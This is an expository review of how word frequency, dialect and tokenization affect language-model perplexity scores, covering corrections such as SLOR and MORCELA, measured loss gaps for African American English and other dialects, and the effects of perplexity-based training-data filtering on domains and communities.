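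A score that correlates with word frequency can still be useful, because surprisal can carry information that frequency lacks. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) used frequency and surprisal to predict the age at which children learn 225 Spanish nouns. Frequency was a strong predictor, and each of six surprisal measures explained at most an extra 1.1% of the variation. But surprisal from one of the same models did predict adults' reading times beyond frequency and word length, even when the model had only the previous three words as context.

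### Subtracting word frequency with SLOR

Linguists have long needed a correction because they compare model probabilities with acceptability ratings, which record how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers. Rare words and great length lower a sentence's probability much more than they lower its rating. The usual correction is the **syntactic log-odds ratio** (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein introduced in 2012. For a sentence of n tokens with log-likelihood ℓ:

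SLOR = (ℓ − u) / n, where u = Σ ln p(wᵢ)

The sum u is the log-probability the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on its overall frequency. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that SLOR is the average PMI between each token and the text before it. For the jackals sentence, this average is 5.70, the total reduction from context divided by four.

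A comparison with the scrambled sentence "He to went school" shows how SLOR can reverse a ranking. Suppose "he", "to", "went" and "school" have unigram probabilities of 0.004, 0.025, 0.0005 and 0.0004. In the scrambled order, their probabilities in context are 0.02, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02. In the correct order, "He went to school", they are 0.02, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Sentence | ℓ | u | Perplexity | SLOR | (ℓ − 0.645u) / n |
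|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackals yelp at dusk | −22.33 | −45.14 | 266 | 5.70 | 1.69 |
| He to went school | −20.95 | −24.64 | 188 | 0.92 | −1.26 |
| He went to school | −11.33 | −24.64 | 17 | 3.33 | 1.14 |

Perplexity ranks the scrambled sentence above the one about jackals. SLOR correctly ranks the jackals sentence far above the scrambled one. However, SLOR also ranks it well above "He went to school", although both sentences are natural, so the correction has turned a penalty for rare words into a bonus.

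### Learning how much to subtract

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found that SLOR overcorrects in real models too. Their alternative, MORCELA, replaces SLOR's fixed weights with two fitted numbers:

MORCELA = (ℓ − βu + γ) / n

The weight β sets how much of the frequency term to subtract. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones, because the formula divides γ by n. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The researchers estimated β and γ for each model by linear regression on American speakers' ratings of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal.

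The best β was below 1 for every model. In the Pythia family it was 0.896 at 70 million parameters and 0.645 at 12 billion. In the OPT family it was 0.743 for the smallest model and 0.611 for the largest. The last column of the table above uses the weight for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and leaves out γ, which would raise all three scores equally because the sentences have the same length. The jackals sentence still beats the scrambled one, but its lead over "He went to school" shrinks from 2.4 to 0.6.

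Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the smaller weights to the larger models being better at predicting rare tokens in context. They checked this on about 100 million tokens of held-out text and found that models that predicted rare tokens better generally had a lower β and scores closer to human ratings.

For a rare source, SLOR can overcorrect by much more. If a word occurs only in a source with a share of 0.007%, that share is a factor in the word's unigram probability, so SLOR adds 9.6 nats every time the word appears. The source's rarity lowers an ideal model's log-probability only once per text, so for a text with ten such words, SLOR would add at least ten times what the rarity had subtracted. This correction could be about right for a weak model whose surprisal closely follows frequency.

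MORCELA's improvement came mainly from learning γ rather than β. For the largest Pythia model, fitting only β reduced the squared prediction error by 1% compared with SLOR, fitting only γ reduced it by 20%, and fitting both reduced it by 26%. SLOR's way of correcting for length therefore added more error on this dataset than its way of correcting for word frequency. With both numbers fitted, the correlation with human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.86 between two random halves of the human raters.

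Larger models matched these human ratings more closely but matched human reading times less closely. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that word frequency may matter more while someone is reading than when they judge a finished sentence. If so, the right amount of frequency to subtract depends on both the model and what the score is meant to measure. Their fitted weights come from a small set of English sentences, so a developer could not simply reuse them to filter web pages.

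All these corrections need word counts, which are hard to get when a developer has not released the training data. For the OPT models, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated token frequencies from text generated by the largest model they tested. Hu and colleagues used a sample of web pages instead. Approximate counts may often be enough, since the two frequency estimates in the metaphor study gave similar results.

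Even accurate counts cannot correct for unusual content. Hu and colleagues point out that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", which the researchers attribute to people seldom writing about several moons. They also tested five scores, including SLOR, on English sentences from five datasets. None of the scores had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better, at about 80%, when choosing between two nearly identical sentences, because the content was similar.

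### Subtracting the probability of a whole answer

Frequency causes a similar problem when a model chooses between answers by their probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than a worse option that uses more common words. Reward models can also favour frequent tokens.

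The paper's correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short, neutral prompt:

score(y) = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | x_domain)

Here y is the answer, x is the full question and x_domain is a phrase such as "the answer is:". The score is PMI for a whole answer, adapted to the task. Unlike SLOR, it takes its baseline from the model, so it needs no word counts. It also accounts for word order and common phrases in the answer.

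The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common-sense questions, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability over tokens raised it to 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues observe that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings were machine-written and odd on their own. An ending's own low probability was therefore useful evidence against it, and the subtraction removed that evidence.

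Word frequency may also partly explain why simple averaging works. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into several pieces and to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in an answer may therefore roughly measure how rare its words are. If they are right, ordinary loss per token already partly corrects for word frequency, and subtracting the full unigram term removes some of the frequency effect twice.

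## How large the gap between dialects is, and how much is due to rarity

Dialects differ in more than word frequency. African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that some researchers call AAVE, has its own grammar, pronunciation and idioms, and people who write it often respell words to match the pronunciation. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that American schools teach. Everyday texts in AAE and SAE also differ in topic and style, so researchers compare texts with the same meaning to isolate the effect of dialect.

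### The gap on matched texts

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared the loss of nine base models on SAE and AAE versions of 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. All nine had a higher loss on the AAE versions. The mean gap was 0.56 nats per token, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

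A gap of 0.56 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.56, or about 1.75. If the SAE version of a text had a perplexity of 20, the AAE version would have 35, and a filter with a cut-off of 30 would keep the SAE version and reject the AAE version.

Yang also reports perplexity ratios for two other collections. One pairs tweets in AAE with SAE versions that people wrote. The other consists of SAE passages converted into five dialects using grammatical rules.

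| Texts | Dialect | Perplexity relative to SAE | Equivalent gap in nats | Pairs with higher perplexity in the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | AAE | 1.65 | 0.50 | 96% |
| Tweets | AAE | 2.89 | 1.06 | 92% |
| Rule-made | AAE | 3.13 | 1.14 | 100% |
| Rule-made | Chicano | 1.46 | 0.38 | 100% |
| Rule-made | Appalachian | 2.10 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Rule-made | Indian | 3.99 | 1.38 | 100% |
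| Rule-made | Singaporean | 4.92 | 1.59 | 100% |

The ratio for the reasoning problems is a little below 1.75 because these figures are medians and cover more models, including instruction-tuned ones. The gap for AAE is about twice as large on tweets as on reasoning problems, so no single number describes it.

If rarity causes the gap, it must do so mainly through what the models have failed to learn. Over a problem of 100 tokens, a gap of 0.56 nats per token adds up to 56 nats, far more than the 9.6 nats that a share of 0.007% could add to a perfect model's total loss.

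### Whether the tokenizer is responsible

Tokenizers tend to split dialect spellings into more pieces. In Yang's example, "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three. Across seven tokenizers, the AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions.

Yang tested whether this splitting causes the gap by feeding nine instruction-tuned models the reasoning problems one character at a time, without changing their weights. Yang measured entropy, the models' average uncertainty about the next token. With normal tokenization, entropy was higher on the AAE version in 93% of pairs. Character-level input left that figure unchanged, while the difference in accuracy between SAE and AAE problems grew in five models and shrank in four.

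The way a tokenizer splits the input therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But these models learned from text split into ordinary tokens, so the tokenizer may still have affected what they learned about AAE. The test also did not measure loss, so it does not show how much of the 0.56 nats would remain.

Extra tokens can make the gap look smaller, as they can with unfamiliar scripts. When Yang translated the SAE problems into Khmer, a language with little training text, perplexity fell to 0.38 times its value in English.

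Arabic offers a cleaner comparison. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) measured Llama-2-7B's bits per character on matched standard and dialect texts. The model's tokenizer breaks all Arabic into very small pieces, so standard Arabic took 5.43 tokens per word and the dialects 5.46. The dialects still took 2.7 bits per character, compared with 2.3 for standard Arabic. The true gap is probably larger, because three of the dialect test sets reportedly overlap heavily with the standard one.

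### Comparison with random noise

Yang also introduced random errors into the SAE problems. Inserting stray characters at a rate of 5% multiplied perplexity by 1.58, and deleting 15% of characters multiplied it by 2.06. The AAE versions fell between the two, with a perplexity 1.65 times that of the original SAE problems.

This comparison shows that the size of a gap is weak evidence of its cause. No model can predict where a random character will appear or which one it will be, so part of the extra loss from noise is source entropy. A gap as large as the one for AAE can therefore arise even when no rare dialect is involved.

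However, AAE lowered accuracy on the problems by 3.09 percentage points, while the noise and the translations lowered it by at most 1.23. Deleting characters raised perplexity more than AAE did but lowered accuracy less, so unexpected spellings probably don't fully explain the models' difficulty with AAE.

Yang's other test compared the gradients of different texts. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model's parameters. Yang used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. Yang concludes that models find the dialect version harder to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

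The evidence supports only the conclusion that a text's form can affect its gradient more than its meaning does. SAE problems with 15% of their characters deleted had a similarity of 0.36 to the originals, almost the same as the AAE versions. Low similarity therefore does not indicate that a dialect was rare in training. Measuring how hard AAE is to learn would require training a model on it.

### Other explanations for the gap

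Yang trained no models and did not vary the amount of AAE in the training data. The study shows that the gap exists, but several factors besides rarity could explain some or all of it.

African American English (AAE) may have higher entropy than standard English, making it less predictable even for a model that has seen plenty of it. Many writers switch between AAE and standard forms, such as "she working" and "she is working", so more words are plausible at each point. If this were the whole explanation, the gap would remain in a model trained on equal amounts of both varieties. Comparing texts with the same meaning does not rule this out, because two ways of saying the same thing can differ in predictability.

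Leaving out predictable words can also raise the average loss per token. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a total loss of 30 nats, or 3.0 per token. If the dialect version omits two of those tokens, each with a loss of 0.5 nats, and nothing else changes, the remaining eight have a total loss of 29 nats, or 3.6 per token. Such omissions may partly explain the high ratios for the rule-made Indian and Singaporean texts, which had fewer tokens than their SAE originals. They cannot explain the ratio for the rule-made AAE texts, which had more tokens than their originals.

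One result suggests that source entropy does not fully explain the higher loss on AAE. If a model knew both varieties perfectly, its average uncertainty would equal its average loss on each, so uncertainty and loss would rise by the same amount from SAE to AAE. Yang found that uncertainty rose by only 0.29 nats, about half the gap in loss. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty figure comes from instruction-tuned models and the loss figure from base models, and instruction tuning can make a model overconfident.

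**Variable spelling.** Many dialects have no agreed spelling. If unfamiliar spellings caused the gap, getting a model used to irregular spelling should narrow it. Srivastava and Chiang tested this by continuing to train Llama-2-7B on mostly standard German, Italian and Arabic web pages, either unchanged or with random spelling errors. These are the results in bits per character:

| Language | Variety | Before | After training on clean text | After training on misspelled text |
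|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Standard | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| German | Dialects | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Italian | Standard | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian | Dialect | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Arabic | Standard | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Arabic | Dialects | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The gaps barely changed, and overall, training on misspelled text reduced them no more than training on clean text did. But misspelled text did help the model process dialect. A simple classifier that used the model's internal representations to identify what a speaker wanted improved from 61.1% to 71.2% on German dialects.

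The remaining gap could come from dialect words and grammar that were rare in the model's training data. It could also come from inherently unpredictable spelling, since a model can learn that a word has several spellings without being able to predict which one a writer will choose.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) points out that most evaluations of bias against AAE and similar varieties have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text. Artificial text cannot be the main cause of the gap, however, because the ratio for tweets by AAE writers (2.89) is close to the ratio for rule-made AAE (3.13). If models had a high loss on rule-made AAE mainly because nobody writes that way, the gap should be much smaller for real AAE. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because they come from different kinds of text, and people who rewrite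 tweets in SAE may also tidy up slang and abbreviations that have nothing to do with AAE.

The SAE reasoning problems come from public tests that may be in the models' training data, while the AAE versions are newer. Memorisation could therefore lower the loss on the SAE versions only. For the tweets, the AAE text is the original and the SAE text is the rewrite, so memorisation would have the opposite effect. The gap is larger for the tweets, so memorisation is not a general explanation, though it may contribute to the 0.56-nat gap on the reasoning problems.

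None of these studies measures how much each factor contributes. The effect of rarity could be larger than 0.56 nats, because the AAE versions could have lower source entropy than the SAE ones, which would hide part of the effect.

### Differences between countries

English also varies between countries, and so does the amount of English each country contributes to the web. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. To keep topics similar, they built sets of 250 tweets, each with one tweet for every word on a fixed list of common words such as "money" and "school". They computed perplexity for more than 86,000 sets under six models from the OPT and BLOOM families, all now old and with at most 3 billion parameters.

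Under the largest OPT model, average perplexity was 1.17 standard deviations below the overall mean for the United States and 0.84 below for the United Kingdom, but 1.06 above for India and 1.38 above for Malaysia. Perplexity also varied widely within some countries, especially India and Indonesia.

Training data could explain part of this pattern. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that all six training corpora it examined favoured American forms over British ones. Where the two spellings differ, the American one often made up more than 70% of occurrences. With a 70:30 split and no contextual clues to the dialect, a model that matched these frequencies would give the British spelling 0.85 nats more surprisal than the American one. A few British spellings earlier in the text should remove most of that difference.

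But Dunn and colleagues could not test the link directly, because they did not know where in the world the models' training data came from. Neither a country's population nor its income per person predicted how well the models fitted its tweets, and neither did the volume of international air travel at each location. The scores may reflect unfamiliar local names as well as dialect.

Mostly the same places had high perplexity under the OPT and BLOOM models, with correlations in the upper 0.80s except for the smallest BLOOM model. The training corpora for both may have contained little text from the same places. Alternatively, tweets from some places may be harder for any model to predict, like the domains in *Paloma* that had high perplexity under all six models.

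### Perplexity as a measure of dialect distance

Some linguists use perplexity to estimate how far a dialect is from the standard language. In *Perplexity as a Metric for Dialectal Distance*, Chatzikyriakidis, Psaltaki and colleagues (2026) applied seven models to 25,000 words each of Standard Modern Greek and eight other varieties. Under Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 6 for the standard, 12 for the closely related Heptanesian and 25 for Cypriot. It was 68 for Tsakonian, which descends from a different branch of ancient Greek, and 89 for Griko, which developed in isolation in southern Italy.

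Perplexity also correlated at 0.87, on average, with a distance based on how well a standard compression program exploits similarities between two texts. The program has no training data, so training share cannot affect this distance. This suggests that perplexity does reflect linguistic distance, although the comparison covered only a few varieties and their compression distances were nearly equal.

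A dialect's distance from standard Greek is hard to separate from its rarity, because the most divergent varieties also tend to have few speakers and little written text. A model can also learn less about these varieties from standard Greek. Krikri, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Greek, had a gap of 2.28 bits per character between Griko and the standard, only slightly smaller than the 2.47 for Llama 3.1 8B.

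The type of text also mattered. Cretan had a perplexity of 63, about twice that of Pontic (32), even though dialectologists consider Pontic one of the more divergent varieties. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues attribute this to the Cretan sample being mostly rhymed folk verse.

Tokenization also distorted comparisons between models. Griko's perplexity was 14.5 times that of standard Greek under Llama 3.1 8B but 3.6 times under Llama 2 7B, whose tokenizer splits Greek text nearly letter by letter. In bits per character, the two models' gaps were much closer to each other, at 2.47 and 1.83.

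### Training on more dialect text

The direct way to measure the effect of rarity is to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of a dialect and compare their losses on the same texts. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this by training models from scratch, so it is unknown how much of the gap for AAE is due to rarity.

The closest experiment continued the training of existing models. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, gave nine models additional text in Québec French. They did their most detailed tests on CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters. The Québec text was half formal writing, such as literature and news, and half informal text, mostly from web forums. The last column below is the difference in loss that follows from the two perplexities:

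| Additional Québec text (tokens) | Additional standard text (tokens) | Perplexity, Québec French | Perplexity, standard French | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.24 | 8.31 | 0.73 |
| 15 million | 15 million | 16.22 | 8.47 | 0.65 |
| 30 million | None | 15.99 | 9.62 | 0.51 |
| 60 million | None | 15.67 | 9.84 | 0.47 |

Training on more Québec text lowered the loss on Québec French by only 0.10 nats after 60 million tokens. The gap narrowed by 0.26 nats, mostly because the model got worse at standard French. Reporting only the gap would have made the training look much more effective than it was.

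This experiment probably understates how much a model could gain from more dialect text. Khan and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, a method they note produces relatively small updates. A model that saw more Québec French throughout its training might learn much more. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of test texts, which were not matched in meaning.

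Factors other than the amount of text also affect how well fine-tuning teaches a dialect. *GRDD+* (2025) fine-tuned models on four Greek dialects and found that the models produced good Northern Greek, even though only 1.7% of the examples were in that dialect. The paper suggests that Northern Greek may be closer to standard Greek, or that its examples may have been better.

In the Québec study, the choice of texts affected perplexity more than the amount. When Khan and colleagues left out literary works but kept the total amount of training text the same, perplexity on Québec French fell from 15.91 to 10.46, or 0.42 nats. But the model's score on a test of regional expressions also fell, from 33.7 to 28.3. They conclude that removing the literature made the held-out text easier to predict but deprived the model of the regional vocabulary it needed to learn.

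## Filtering training data by perplexity

A model's higher loss on a dialect or a specialised source matters more once developers use that loss to choose training text. A filter that rejects such text leaves the next model with fewer examples of it, and if that model is later used for scoring, it may assign the text an even higher loss.

### From scores to a selection

A perplexity filter scores text with a language model, which is usually small because it has to process the whole pool of candidate text. Developers can train this model on a curated corpus. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan et al., 2024) reproduces a widely used version of the filter, which uses a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia. This model predicts each word from the four before it, and it assigns low perplexity to text whose wording resembles Wikipedia's.

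Alternatively, developers can train the scoring model on a random sample of the pool itself. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, training a 125-million-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. They interpret the model's perplexity as a measure of a text's difficulty because the model was trained on the same mixture of sources that it scores. A third option is a ready-made model, such as the one that *LegalOne* applied to legal and general text. Developers then don't have to train a scoring model, but they usually don't know how much of its training data came from each source.

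The developer ranks the documents by perplexity and keeps the low, middle, or high band. If the developer keeps half of the pool, the low band is everything below the median, the middle band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the high band is everything above the median.

The low band favours low-entropy sources and sources familiar to the scoring model, so it keeps boilerplate and repetition as well as standard prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* notes earlier findings that perplexity filters often misclassify repetitive noise as valid text. The high band favours unfamiliar or information-rich writing, along with garbled text. The middle band drops both extremes, on the assumption that models learn little from very predictable text and that very unpredictable text is mostly noise.

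Ankner and colleagues ranked the text in two datasets by perplexity and tested keeping the low, middle or high half. The Pile has 22 domains, and only 15.61% of it comes from general web pages, while Dolma takes 81.31% of its text from Common Crawl. Keeping the high half worked best for the Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma. A choice that worked for one dataset could make results worse on the other, so low perplexity is not a general sign of useful training text.

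### Domains lost through predictability

Ankner and colleagues also measured how pruning changed the mixture of domains. In both pools, the share of web text rose and the share of technical text, such as code and scientific papers, fell. The change was larger in the Pile, where the shares of two web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical papers from PubMed Central each fell by two-thirds or more.

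These changes are close to the largest possible. A filter that keeps half of a pool can at most double a domain's share, and only if it keeps all of that domain's text. The filter must therefore have kept nearly all of the two web collections. It kept only about a sixth of the text from a domain whose share fell to a third of its original value.

Rarity is an unlikely explanation for these losses. The filter on the Pile kept the high-perplexity half, so a domain that the scoring model had failed to learn would have gained share. Code and scientific papers more likely lost share because they are predictable. Programs repeat names and syntax, and papers repeat set phrases and formatting. This is an effect of source entropy, and training the scoring model on more code would probably make code lose more by lowering its perplexity further.

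The frequency confound can hurt or help a rare source, depending on which perplexity band the filter keeps. A dialect with high perplexity is at a disadvantage when the filter keeps the low band and at an advantage when it keeps the high band. When the filter keeps the middle band, the result depends on whether the dialect's scores exceed the upper cut-off.

### What pruning does to benchmark scores

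Perplexity filtering does improve models on average. Ankner and colleagues trained models on pruned and unpruned versions of both pools, then tested them on 33 question-answering tasks. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to a perfect score. These are the results for the overall average and for symbolic problem solving, a category that includes arithmetic and formal languages:

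| Pool | Model size (parameters) | Half kept | Average, unpruned → pruned | Symbolic, unpruned → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 billion | High | 13.73 → 15.62 | 3.53 → 3.36 |
| The Pile | 3 billion | High | 18.63 → 20.67 | 4.88 → 2.91 |
| Dolma | 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 → 15.35 | 3.58 → 3.44 |
| Dolma | 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 → 19.79 | 4.40 → 3.30 |

The models trained on pruned data also learned faster. Those trained on unpruned data needed 1.14 to 1.45 times as many training steps to reach the same average score. The advantage in average score persisted when the researchers trained the smaller models five times longer, although on Dolma it shrank from 1.51 points to 0.84.

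Symbolic scores fell in all four comparisons. The declines were tiny for the smaller models, but for the larger ones they were 40% on the Pile and 25% on Dolma. The loss of code and papers is a plausible cause. Ankner and colleagues leave to future work the effect on tasks related to the heavily pruned domains.

Their results also show why developers shouldn't judge a filter by the resulting model's perplexity. On held-out text from the unpruned Pile, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 after pruning, even though its benchmark average improved. The pruned training data no longer matched the mixture of the test text, so the model did worse on the kinds of text the filter had removed.

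Seo and colleagues found a larger trade-off. They took 6.3 billion tokens of Dolma, split them into blocks of 512 tokens, and kept half of the blocks with each of several filters. They then trained models on each selection for about six billion tokens, so the models saw the filtered text roughly twice. The scores below are for models with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same scale as before but with 20 tasks:

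| Filter | Average | Common-sense reasoning | Symbolic problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 0.44 | 13.22 |
| Quality classifier | 7.09 | 6.11 | 11.93 |
| Comparison of n-gram frequencies with books and Wikipedia | 7.56 | 6.84 | 12.67 |
| Perplexity, middle half | 8.22 | 11.91 | 7.91 |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.27 | 11.13 |

Perplexity filtering raised the average by 2.44 points, but nearly all the gain came from common-sense reasoning, where the unfiltered model scored close to chance. Without that category's contribution, the average would have risen by only 0.14 points. The score for symbolic problem solving fell by two fifths.

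Filtering does not have to lower symbolic scores this much, since all the other filters kept them above 11. With models of 137 million parameters, perplexity filtering again had the lowest symbolic score, 7.84 compared with 12.83 without a filter, and it improved the average by just 0.30.

Seo and colleagues conclude that perplexity fails to preserve small but meaningful kinds of data, whereas token frequency is more robust. But code makes up 13.4% of Dolma, so it is not rare. The scoring model was trained on a random sample of the pool and could have learned code quite well. If so, the filter may have discarded code for being too predictable, as happened on the Pile. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell whether the filter discarded code because it was too rare or too predictable.

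The two filters by Seo and colleagues also overlap only partly. When perplexity and average token frequency were each used to mark 10% of 600,000 Dolma documents as outliers, nearly half of the documents marked by one were also marked by the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Word frequency therefore accounts for a good part of what the perplexity filter removes, but the rest depends on the model's use of context or on how individual tokens vary.

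### Whose web pages resemble Wikipedia

Benchmarks measure how a filter affects a model's performance, but not whose writing it removes. To study this, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which they used to identify the site's topic, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. One was the Wikipedia perplexity model, and the others were quality classifiers, a set of rules and language identifiers.

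To compare filters with different scales, the researchers simulated keeping only the best-scoring 10% of pages, and separately removing only the worst-scoring 10%. With no preference among topics, each topic would keep 10% of its pages in the first case and lose 10% in the second. These are the most favoured and least favoured topics under the perplexity filter, which the researchers labelled with typical words:

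| Topic | Pages kept in the top 10% | Topic | Pages removed in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| law, legal | 24% | fashion, women | 24% |
| research, university | 20% | online, store | 23% |
| god, church | 19% | quality, equipment | 21% |
| music, band | 18% | products, quality | 21% |
| film, production | 17% | furniture, jewelry | 20% |

Occupations followed a similar pattern. The strict filter kept 30% of the pages by law clerks, while the lenient one removed 17% of those by jewelry designers. Pages linked to more prestigious occupations tended to get slightly better scores from both the perplexity filter and the quality classifiers.

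Unfamiliar subject matter cannot be the whole explanation. Across the 50 topics, the perplexity filter's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of a language identifier, a program that estimates how likely a page is to be in English. Lucy and colleagues read samples of pages from topics with low English scores and found lists of product names and specifications. Such lists are hard for almost any model to predict and contain little connected prose. The filter was probably detecting this format to some extent, and removing it may be reasonable if the aim is to teach a model to write prose.

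The perplexity filter agreed much less with a classifier whose examples of good text also came from Wikipedia, with a correlation of 0.38. The classifier favoured research, film and music, and most often rejected pages about cleaning services and homes. Fashion and online shops were not among its five most rejected topics.

The two methods differ because the classifier also learned from ordinary web pages, which served as its examples of bad text. If a classifier sees equal amounts of both kinds, its ideal score for a text x is

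ln p(x | Wikipedia) − ln p(x | web)

A perplexity filter and a classifier can define "quality" differently even when both use Wikipedia as the reference corpus. The filter uses only a page's log-probability under the Wikipedia distribution, divided by length, while the classifier compares that log-probability with the one under the web distribution. A list of product names is improbable under both distributions, so its perplexity is very high but its classifier score can be moderate. A page advertising a cleaning service is easy to predict, but the classifier rejects it because it is much more typical of the web than of Wikipedia.

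Several of the ten filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. Topic explains part of this, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian websites were in the "quality, equipment" group, which the perplexity filter removed at about twice the average rate. The language identifiers still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers accounted for topic, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. A country's economic output was not significantly related to the scores of its pages.

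These results cover single filters applied to pages that one language identifier had already accepted as English. In practice, developers apply several filters in sequence, so an early filter may remove pages that a later one would have rejected.

### African American English in training corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how much AAE reaches training corpora and how filters treat it. They ran a dialect classifier over eight complete corpora and samples of four very large ones. The table shows the share of documents that it labelled as AAE. It includes a second version of C4 and both parts of Dolmino, a corpus for the OLMo 2 models:

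| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| Dolmino, dolmino-mix part | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Dolmino, olmo-mix part (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

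For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that about 10% of Americans speak AAE. The most heavily filtered corpora tend to have the smallest shares of AAE. FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational content, has about one thirtieth of FineWeb's share. The figure for RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, is uncertain by ±0.09 percentage points.

The two versions of C4 differ by one filter, which removes documents containing words on a blocklist. The filter doesn't use likelihood, yet it removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those labelled African American English (AAE). A low share of AAE in a corpus is therefore not evidence that a perplexity filter removed it.

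The scarcity of everyday AAE in training data may be due more to what is available online than to filtering. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of natural AAE speech, which most of the filters favored over lyrics and tweets, are not widely available online. If a crawl contains little everyday AAE, a better filter cannot add more.

#### How reliable the dialect labels are

All these shares depend on a classifier that was developed on tweets. Three annotators, all native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics or language technology, checked a sample of the C4 documents that it had labelled as AAE:

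| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The annotators confirmed about 42% of the labels, weighted by the number of documents in each row. The classifier was less accurate when it was more confident. Deas and colleagues suggest that it reacts to individual tokens, such as abbreviations in search terms and the names of artists like Lil Wayne. In other corpora, it labelled computer code and rows of number signs as AAE.

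The true shares could therefore be less than half of those reported. They could also be higher than reported, because the annotators checked only documents that the classifier had selected and so could not measure how much AAE it missed. Text with genuine AAE features was not always representative. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

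#### What the 16 filters preferred

Deas and colleagues then compared how 16 filters scored AAE and SAE documents from RedPajama-v2. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models asked to rate a text. Thirteen gave the AAE documents lower average scores and so were more likely to remove them.

Only one of the 16 filters measured perplexity, using an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia, so at least 12 of the 13 were other kinds of filter. The paper names two of the three exceptions, and both are classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good text. It does not give a separate figure in the text for the perplexity filter, so the count of 13 does not show whether perplexity filtering removes more AAE than SAE.

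The two named exceptions may reflect topic more than dialect. Many documents labelled AAE are about hip hop or consist of artists' names. Wikipedia covers music extensively, and the Wikipedia classifier in *AboutMe* kept twice the average share of pages about bands. Such a classifier could easily favour a page about a rapper without favouring the way AAE speakers write.

A similar problem affects the other 13 filters. The researchers tested them only on documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8. In C4, annotators found AAE features in only about 30% of documents above that level. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the comparison were not in AAE, and they included the lists and fragments that a quality filter is supposed to remove. The "AAE" documents were also about a third shorter than the SAE documents, which could affect some scores.

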